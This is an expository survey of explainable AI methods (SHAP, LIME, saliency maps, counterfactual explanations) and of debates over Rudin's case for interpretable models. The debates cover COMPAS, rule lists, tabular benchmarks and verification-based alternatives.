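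Selbæk and Hammer tested how much of a model's behaviour SHAP and LIME attributions capture. They combined many individual explanations into one curve per feature, then added up the values from the curves and compared the total with the model's predictions on new data. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the predictions and the LIME curves for about 54 per cent. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76 per cent, so much of its deficit came from coefficients that were too small. These figures measure how well a model's explanations collectively summarise its outputs. They do not establish that any one explanation is right, or that the model computes its predictions by adding up contributions.

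### Saliency maps

LIME can explain an image by removing patches, but a faster method is available to anyone with access to the inside of the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score S that a network gives an image for some class, such as "dog". Near a particular image I₀, a linear function approximates this score:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

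Each element of w is a derivative, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes. Back-propagation, which also computes derivatives during training, finds all of them in a single backward pass. To draw the saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and, in a colour image, keep the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly.

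Derivatives measure how sensitive a classifier's output is to small changes in each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributed. A large change to part of the image may have an effect that the derivatives do not predict. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tests large changes more directly by covering parts of the image and observing how the classifier's output changes.

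The loan model shows how much a derivative can depend on details that never affect a decision. Suppose the bank's program multiplies a by b. At (1, 1), the derivative for each input is 1, so both inputs look important. The program could make the same decision about every possible applicant by instead adding a and b and approving if the sum exceeds 1.5, as a perceptron would. A tiny change to either input would then leave the sum above 1.5, so both derivatives would be 0 and neither input would look important.

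Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in photographs. In a 2013 competition, their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained on labels that named the objects but did not mark where they were, and the result shows that the bright areas of a map often fall on or near the object. But people expect a good explanation to highlight the object, so a map can look convincing for that reason alone. Checking whether the map accurately reflects the network requires a separate test.

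### Searching for a counterfactual

The methods so far assign numbers to parts of the input. A counterfactual search returns another input, one that would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues find it by reversing the usual arrangement of training. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example x until it becomes a suitable counterfactual x′. It minimises

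λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. It is computed by searching for an altered case x′ that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first term, weighted by λ, is small when the model's output for x′ is close to the desired output y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to the original case. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, it is repeated from several random starting points, and the different results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

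The approved applicant has two possible counterfactuals, because losing her steady income or having a bad record would each reverse the approval. The two changes are equally small, so the search could return either one, and a user who sees only one learns only one of the two conditions. A refused applicant with steady income and a bad record gets a better answer from this method than from the surrogate. The only single change that would help her is a clean record, and the counterfactual correctly leaves out her income.

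In a realistic model, the answer depends heavily on the distance d. In Wachter and colleagues' model of law students' grades, one student had a previous grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a predicted result below the mean. They searched for the changes that would raise the prediction to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4. This describes the network correctly but can't help a student, because the grade scale ends at about 4. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an unrealistic change in them counted as small. When the researchers adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies, the search returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which is also correct for the network and could help a student.

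As a first choice, they recommend dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of the feature's typical spread, and adding up the results. This tends to concentrate the change in a few features, making the result easier to communicate. The search must also be limited to possible values. It initially gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The researchers fixed this by running the search separately for each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

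Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images, because nobody has a simple list of the pixel arrangements that make a possible photograph. Researchers already use almost the same search to produce adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for people to notice that make a network label an image differently. Such a change would be true but useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues say counterfactuals cannot be relied on for images until researchers can better characterise what real images look like.

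The search is efficient because it uses the network's derivatives, so whoever runs it this way needs access to the model's internals, although the applicant does not.

### What LIME makes transparent

Creel assesses LIME by asking which of her three kinds of transparency it provides. Her example is a system that diagnoses flu, for which LIME might produce the list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". She counts this as partial functional transparency, because it tells the doctor which high-level features mattered to one patient's diagnosis but not the general rule the system uses to diagnose patients. She thinks LIME can still expose strange correlations, such as toe injuries helping to predict short-sightedness, and the husky experiment supports this.

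The loan example suggests some caution even here. LIME correctly identifies the two features that mattered in the applicant's approval, but presents them as separate contributions when the model requires both. The doctor could make a similar mistake by assuming that a headache counts towards flu regardless of the other symptoms.

LIME provides no structural transparency, because it uses only the model's outputs. It would give the same explanation for the program that multiplies the two inputs as for the one that adds them and compares the sum with 1.5. It provides no run transparency either. If a clerk had entered somebody else's bad credit record, LIME would explain the refusal as it would for an applicant whose own record was bad.

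Creel also points out that the diagnostic system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors in its artificial neurons and never builds the short linear model of symptoms that the list implies. She calls the list "an ersatz explanation" added on top of how the program actually works. LIME can also misdescribe a model that anyone could follow. A bank's program might check income first and, if it is steady, go on to check the record. This program never adds anything up, but LIME would still explain its approvals as a sum.

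## Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Creel gave LIME partial credit because a doctor can learn something about one diagnosis from its short list of symptoms. Cynthia Rudin gives such explanations much less credit, at least for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes in courts and hospitals perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and defenders of explanations are still replying to it.

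Her main argument concerns fidelity, and runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model, built to reproduce most of what the first one does.
2. If the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first, because the explanation could make the predictions by itself.
3. If it does not match everywhere, it is wrong about some cases.
4. People who rely on an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.
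5. When the stakes are high, nobody should trust an explanation that may be wrong in a way they cannot detect, or trust a model on the strength of one.

If the black box is still needed, its explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and in a high-stakes decision neither the explanation nor the model can be trusted. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that matches the black box 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 defendants, 100 would get a wrong explanation, and no defendant would know whether hers was wrong.

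This argument is about surrogate models, so it applies directly to LIME. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) applies it more widely, on the grounds that all post-hoc methods fit a local surrogate. A counterfactual search doesn't fit a surrogate, and Rudin has separate objections to counterfactuals.

### Matching outputs and matching computation

Rudin says that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model. This is true if "equal" means giving the same output for every input. A simple formula that always gave the same answers as the bank's model could replace it, but might not explain how the model reached those answers. In the loan example, the linear surrogate reproduced all four decisions while wrongly suggesting that a steady income always helps.

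Rudin makes the same distinction and thinks it matters more than the 90 per cent problem. She imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still be false about the model.

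A rate of agreement thus measures only one kind of fidelity. An explanation could agree with the model about every defendant in a court's records and still depend on a feature the model ignores, such as race. Invented cases are a better test. If an analyst changes a defendant's race but not her age or record, the model's prediction stays the same while the explanation's changes. An explanation that agreed with the model on every possible combination of features could not depend on race, though it might still calculate its predictions differently.

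Rudin's wording needs correcting, but the correction strengthens her conclusion. Even if an explanation matched the model's output in every past case, a judge would not be justified in treating it as the reason for the model's output.

### COMPAS and ProPublica

Rudin thinks journalists made this mistake with COMPAS, a system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe (trading as equivant), keeps the formula secret. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the non-profit news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the scores were racially biased. Its journalists used records from Broward County, Florida, to fit their own formula, which predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, sex, criminal history and other factors. Race had a large weight in their formula, and they concluded that being black raised a defendant's score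 even after allowing for the other factors.

Northpointe rejected the accusation, arguing that COMPAS predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race (Humerick, 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*). *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also disputed ProPublica's work. Rudin objects that ProPublica treated the features of its own formula as those of COMPAS.

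In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out part of the real formula. They took the company's guide for practitioners to mean that the score falls at a constant rate as age rises. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest general reoffending scores (before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale) fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that.

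Rudin and colleagues thought the bend undermined ProPublica's formula, which they describe as assuming that scores change linearly with age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Bands can cause a similar problem because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike even though scores fall with age. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white ones, and if this is also true within the bands, the formula could attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. With one method, boosted decision trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

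These results give some reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion, but they support the researchers' own less strongly. Including race slightly improved the predictions of all four types of model they tried. The researchers also had no answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. Some of the COMPAS questions, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, could be proxies for social class. Rudin and colleagues admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Their reconstruction is also an attempt to explain a black box from outside, so the worry about fidelity applies to it.

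Northpointe later replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description, and that the guide wasn't meant to cover transformations of the variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, which seems a fair reading.

ProPublica's other evidence of bias was that COMPAS had different rates of true and false positives for black and white defendants. ProPublica found this by comparing scores with outcomes, so the finding doesn't depend on how COMPAS calculates the scores. Rudin and colleagues object that the comparison ignores age and criminal history, and that a model using only age would look just as unfair by the same measure. This might be a reason to doubt that the difference is unfair, but it doesn't show that an explanation was misleading.

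COMPAS is also an odd example to use against explainable AI, because even Rudin thinks it is secret rather than too complicated to follow. ProPublica could not run COMPAS on invented defendants, and its records lacked many of the inputs. SHAP varies the inputs of a model that the user can run, so it could attribute a prediction to race only if race were an input. The case is good evidence that guessing at a secret formula is dangerous, but weaker evidence against methods that have full access to a complicated model.

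To avoid this confusion, Rudin suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. This is sensible for surrogates. A judge who reads that black defendants tend to get higher scores is less likely to assume that the formula contains race than one who reads that a defendant got a high score because she is black. But renaming ProPublica's formula would not have made it accurate, since it would still have lacked many of the inputs to COMPAS. The new names also don't suit counterfactuals, which describe what would change one person's result rather than summarising predictions.

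### Explanations that leave things out

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" follows only if an explanation is meant to cover the whole model. An appendix to her paper describes a case where a partial explanation is true. A lender's model refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of what might be hundreds of conditions, such as having at least four bad past trades, or having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. An applicant who meets one condition needs to see only that one, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file. But this explanation comes from the model's actual computation, so the example does not justify methods that approximate a model from outside.

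Counterfactuals are a better example for defenders of post-hoc explanation, since they can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything about the model. Rudin questions their usefulness. The best one for an applicant is the one she would find easiest to act on, and the lender doesn't know which that is. She might find it easier to cut her debt by $5,000 and raise her savings by half, or to get a job that pays $500 more a week. She may also discover that a change is harder than she expected only after starting on it. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

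An explanation can also be true but leave out what people need to know. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show which part of the picture the network relies on, but not why that part should count as evidence for a dog or for a musical instrument.

Rudin adds that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, and a bright outline of a dog looks like a good reason to answer "dog". She points out that a network could produce the same map even if it were always wrong.

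We can't tell from one photograph how often this happens. Sometimes it is enough to know which part of an image a network uses, as it was with the classifier that relied on snow. But a saliency map helps much less when the network uses the right part of the image and misclassifies what is there. This is a serious limitation for a radiologist whose scan has the suspicious area highlighted.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that explanations of single cases can suggest hypotheses about the model for researchers to test, and can draw attention to unusual cases that a general account would miss. This is a good defence of explanations in research, where the hypotheses can be tested. But a defendant at a bail hearing can't wait for a test, so the reply does little to weaken Rudin's conclusion about high-stakes decisions.

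### Judges, typing errors and debugging

Some of Rudin's other objections concern what happens when people use a black box in practice. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is. One Florida defendant who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier crimes got the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to take the charge into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

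Knowing that would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme that isn't in the database. A judge who can't see how many points the defendant got for age or past crimes can't tell how much the programme should count in comparison. Rudin and colleagues think she will then either ignore the score or more or less defer to it, even though it is meant to be only advisory.

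With a published list of inputs, the judge could at least see what COMPAS leaves out. An accurate feature attribution might also show her how much each input affects the score, which would help her judge how much an omitted fact should matter. An interpretable model would show this more reliably, but she can't learn from any model exactly how much weight to give a fact that was never in its data.

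Rudin also worries about typing errors. COMPAS collects more than 130 items of information, and she estimates that if clerks get 1 per cent of them wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. Her estimate is correct and a little cautious, because if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* overstates the problem in claiming that this rate could put several errors in almost every questionnaire, since the chance of two or more is only about 37 per cent.

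But the 1 per cent rate is an assumption, and most of the items don't affect the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the items concern a defendant's needs. In their 2020 reply to critics, Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 items. With 26 items, the chance of at least one error falls to about 23 per cent. With six separate entries, it would be 6 per cent, but some of the inputs to COMPAS combine several answers, so 26 is more realistic.

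Even a much lower chance of error would be worrying when a person's freedom depends on the result. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards, and he could not show that it had affected his score because the formula was secret. A post-hoc explanation of his score would not have corrected the mistake.

But an interpretable model doesn't prevent typing errors either. California used a very simple scoring system, and somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Typing errors are a stronger reason to use fewer inputs and let people check the calculation than to reject explanations.

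Finally, Rudin says that adding an explanation leaves developers with two models to debug instead of one. If the explanation looks strange, the fault could be in either. This does make debugging harder, but an explanation can also help developers find faults. Rudin accepts this when she discusses a network for reading X-rays. The network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. She thinks an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem.

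### From distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model

The 90 per cent example would be less troubling if people could tell which explanations were wrong. Anyone who can run both models can identify the explanations whose output disagrees with the black box's by entering each case into both and comparing the answers. With 1,000 defendants, a court could discard the 100 explanations that disagree and keep the other 900. The premise that people can't tell which explanations are wrong is therefore too strong.

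This check compares only outputs, so some of the remaining 900 explanations could still credit race when the model used age. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) similarly concludes that when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, people can at best test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions themselves. Rudin's premise may be false for the developer, but it is true for the defendant, who has the most to lose and usually can't run either model.

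Rudin's step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is weaker. A bad explanation doesn't make a model less accurate, and a hospital may have other reasons to trust the model, such as tests on its own patients. She also says that if we can't know for certain that an explanation is correct, we can't know whether to trust it. That standard is too high, because nobody is certain that a blood test is right either. It would be more reasonable to ask for a low error rate and some way to find the errors. An explanation that is wrong one time in ten, given to someone who can't check it, meets neither requirement.

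Her conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that an unchecked explanation is not a good enough reason to rely on a black box in a high-stakes decision, even if the explanation usually agrees with the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning but argue that they can still help doctors. We need studies of doctors to find out whether they do, because we can't tell from the fidelity argument alone.

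The fidelity argument also does not establish that an interpretable model is always available. Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. If a hospital did find one, it would have to decide whether to use the black box with an imperfect explanation, use it with no explanation, or not use it. Knowing that the explanation must be wrong somewhere would not settle that choice.

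## Readable models and tested reliability as alternatives

Most objections to post-hoc explanations don't apply to a model that needs no explanation. Rudin therefore recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and believes developers can usually build one that predicts about as well as a black box. Other critics of explainable AI think a hospital needs neither a readable model nor an explanation, as long as it has tested its system properly.

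### The chart behind the trade-off

Many researchers assume that a model people can understand must give up some accuracy, an assumption illustrated by DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Anyone drawing a real version would have to choose which algorithms to compare, and she doubts that comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be fair.

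The chart also seems to show a comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally study the results, correct the data and try again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On fixed data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features. The corrected data would presumably have helped a black box too, so this is better evidence for using interpretable models during development than for using one as the final model.

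### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It consists of three rules, applied in order:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

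For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules by looking for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one error per hundred cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them, and it finished its search on the Broward County data in under a minute. Because it finds the best list by this measure, a developer who gets a poor result knows that the search did not cause it.

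Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it seems to be secret rather than complicated, so matching its accuracy is a weak test for a three-rule model. The match suggests that courts don't need to pay for a secret model, but not that three rules can match a complicated one. To show that interpretable models can compete with complicated ones, Rudin relies on other studies, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

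In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data. Her team won a prize with an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin also has a general argument for expecting such models to exist. It concerns the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

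R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }.

The models whose accuracy falls within a small margin of the best are called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A finite dataset is often not enough to single out one model, so the set may contain many different ones. Rudin suspects that this is common, because quite different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. She argues that the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to follow.

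The last step is the weakest, because a large set of complicated models might not contain a short list of rules. Rudin says only that it "probably" contains simpler functions. But the argument does suggest that interpretable models should do well where many models reach the same limit on accuracy. This may happen in predicting whether someone will be rearrested, which no model can do very accurately because the outcome depends heavily on chance and on facts missing from the database. A clear photograph leaves little doubt about whether it shows a dog, so a complicated model has more to gain from picking up subtle differences.

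If equally accurate models disagree about individuals, a defendant's result depends partly on which model the developer chose. Rudin sees the freedom to choose among such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find easiest to interpret. But a defendant can see from a readable list only which rule decided her case, not why the court uses that list instead of an equally accurate one that would have favoured her.

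### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column records a meaningful fact about it. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 such datasets and found "no strict trade-off". This refutes the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but it doesn't establish how often they are more accurate or by how much.

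The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions on four collections of classification datasets for some of the models in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026). Logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model, are interpretable. XGBoost and CatBoost each combine many decision trees. TabICLv2 is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance that uses the labelled examples in a new dataset to make predictions for it.

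| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM is within a percentage point of both tree-based black boxes on every collection except TALENT, where it trails them by up to two points. Rudin's claim has held up fairly well against the kind of black box that was standard for tabular data when she made it. It holds up less well against TabICLv2, which beats the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points, making 14 to 51 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, also found that deep learning and foundation models now match or beat boosted trees. Rudin included logistic regression among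 the simple models that often perform about as well as complex ones, but it is well behind in these results.

Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the gaps might be different with more data. Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which measure classification quality from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so a developer who had tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance they had to give up for an interpretable model.

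*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes how additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. For example, if two drugs each help a patient alone but harm her together, a model that only adds a separate effect for each drug can't represent this. Developers can add a term for the pair, but the model becomes harder to follow as such terms accumulate.

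It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, were usually best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at classifying cases, and a dataset's properties gave little guidance about which to choose. Methods designed to produce small models took much longer to train.

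Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that a real trade-off requires two aims that can't both be met and a hard choice between them. They argue that once a developer specifies where a model will be used and for what purpose, either some model meets both aims or one option is clearly better on epistemic grounds, without appeal to moral values. This is plausible where an EBM matches the best black box. But if a black box would make 51 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants than a readable model, a court still has to decide how much a defendant's ability to follow the decision is worth, which looks like a moral question.

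### Two proposals for policy

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Since companies would find it harder to profit from secret formulas, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

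The stronger rule would need a definition of "equally well". On BeyondArena, the EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 points, and a regulator would have to decide whether that gap is small enough to count as equal. The regulator would also have to decide how hard a company must look for an alternative, because failing with one or two interpretable methods shows little about the others.

The weaker rule bans nothing, but it would give the company a reason to make the interpretable model look bad. Rudin describes a similar problem in research, where people put more effort into tuning their own methods than into tuning the methods used for comparison. Having someone other than the seller run the comparison would help. Even so, the weaker rule seems the better place to start, because without such comparisons nobody can know where the stronger rule would apply.

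### Images and language

In a photograph, a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into the network. Her example is a prototype network called "This looks like that", which she developed with colleagues. During training, it selects parts of the training photographs that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The network uses these comparisons to produce the label, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. *Interpretable Machine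 Learning* (2021), a later survey she wrote with colleagues, claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, criticised the way these networks measure similarity. The networks compare patches by their internal features, so two patches that count as similar may look nothing alike to a person. The researchers misled the comparisons with deliberately altered images, and even the traces left by ordinary JPEG compression could mislead them. A birdwatcher who sees two similar heads will naturally assume that the network compared their shape or colour. She can check that the similarities add up to the label, but not what made the network count the heads as similar.

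Large language models are a harder case. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) observes that Rudin's advice assumes a developer can still choose between a black box and an interpretable model, and objects that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model to handle the text and a separate system to do the reasoning. In a benefits office, the language model would read an application and suggest values for facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then determine whether the applicant is eligible. The applicant could challenge a specific value or link.

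This would restore some of what Rudin wants, because the office could inspect the part of the system that reaches the decision. But it is still a proposal, and Leonelli describes translating text into the network's variables as its most uncertain component. If the language model misread a payslip, the Bayesian network would calculate correctly from the wrong income. The applicant could at least see the wrong figure, whereas an opaque system might never show it to her. For tasks such as summarising or drafting text, a Bayesian network would have no comparable list of variables to use.

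### Do people understand readable models?

A very long points table would fail Lipton's test of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), he argues that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns against reading too much into a linear model's weights. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems, because vulnerable people may be more likely to get vaccinated. The weight correctly describes how the model uses vaccination, but someone might mistake it for a fact about vaccines.

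Eisenberg and colleagues' own method shows how unclear the distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable models has become. For each new case, it uses a foundation model to find up to 400 similar training cases, then fits a linear formula that makes the prediction. This resembles LIME, except that the formula itself makes the decision, so Rudin's complaint that an explanation may disagree with the model does not apply. On ten datasets, accuracy was 76 per cent with one formula for all cases and 90 per cent with a separate formula for each case.

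The method is more accurate but harder to understand. An applicant can read the formula used for her, but she cannot see why the foundation model rated those 400 people as similar to her. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced which cases the method selected. In a faster version of the method, every weight was zero for 44 per cent of the real cases, so the formulas for those cases gave users no information about the features.

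Even a simple, fully visible model may not help people find its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw its features and weights, while others saw the same model as a black box. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded these participants.

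These participants were members of the public, not appraisers or judges, so experts with more time might do better. The result is still evidence against the common assumption that if a court publishes its model, the people using it will catch its errors. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites another study, of real policy problems, that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. Publishing a readable model lets someone audit it, but the auditor needs time and training, and a judge may have neither during a hearing.

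### Trusting a system because it works

If readable models don't reliably help people catch errors, it may be better to measure the errors directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London (2019) argues that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking its accuracy.

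Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this idea a basis in the philosophy of knowledge. On their view, called *computational reliabilism*, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably gives correct ones. Her evidence for its reliability can include tests of the software and its past successes and failures, none of which requires her to understand how the algorithm works. They add that the doctor and patient still have to discuss treatment, because a reliable diagnosis does not settle what to do about it.

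London's comparison with drugs is a good reply to the claim that nobody should ever rely on a process they can't explain. It also sets a demanding standard, because regulators usually require controlled trials of a drug, and a good score on a hospital's old records is much weaker evidence. The comparison is less helpful outside medicine. A patient who doubts a scan can often have another test, but no test can show whether a defendant would have reoffended.

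Nearly 50 researchers have since proposed replacing explainable AI with a programme centred on verification (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*). They define verification as a systematic process in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how it works inside. They distinguish *trust*, a psychological confidence that familiarity can produce, from *reliance*, which rests on consistent performance. Researchers in explainable AI have mainly tried to build trust, whereas this group wants the scientific community to certify systems so that people have grounds for reliance. They would still have researchers study the insides of models, as technical analysis.

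The distinction is useful because an explanation can increase someone's confidence without making the system better. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021 as evidence that current explanations are inadequate. The study found that most of the systems gave shallow explanations and that few let users interact with the system and adapt it, although this helped understanding most. These findings are a reason to be dissatisfied with those explanations, but they don't show that certification would work better. Another possible response is to build better interactive explanations.

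Rudin gives an example that favours checking outputs. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a secret model from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. People found the mistake by comparing the rating with other air quality models and with the ash on their cars. They could tell the model was wrong without seeing inside it, though they would have needed to see inside to find out why or to predict where it would fail next.

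### What a test record leaves out

A bank that tests its model against real outcomes can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. This makes wrongful refusals much harder to count than bad loans, even though refused applicants are the most likely to complain.

Even a perfect count would describe the model's decisions only as a group. An applicant who learns that 95 per cent of the bank's refusals are correct still can't tell whether hers is among the other 5 per cent, and the bank can cite the figure against her. Leonelli says that a decision is contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it and base a challenge on a specific point of disagreement, which a test record doesn't provide.

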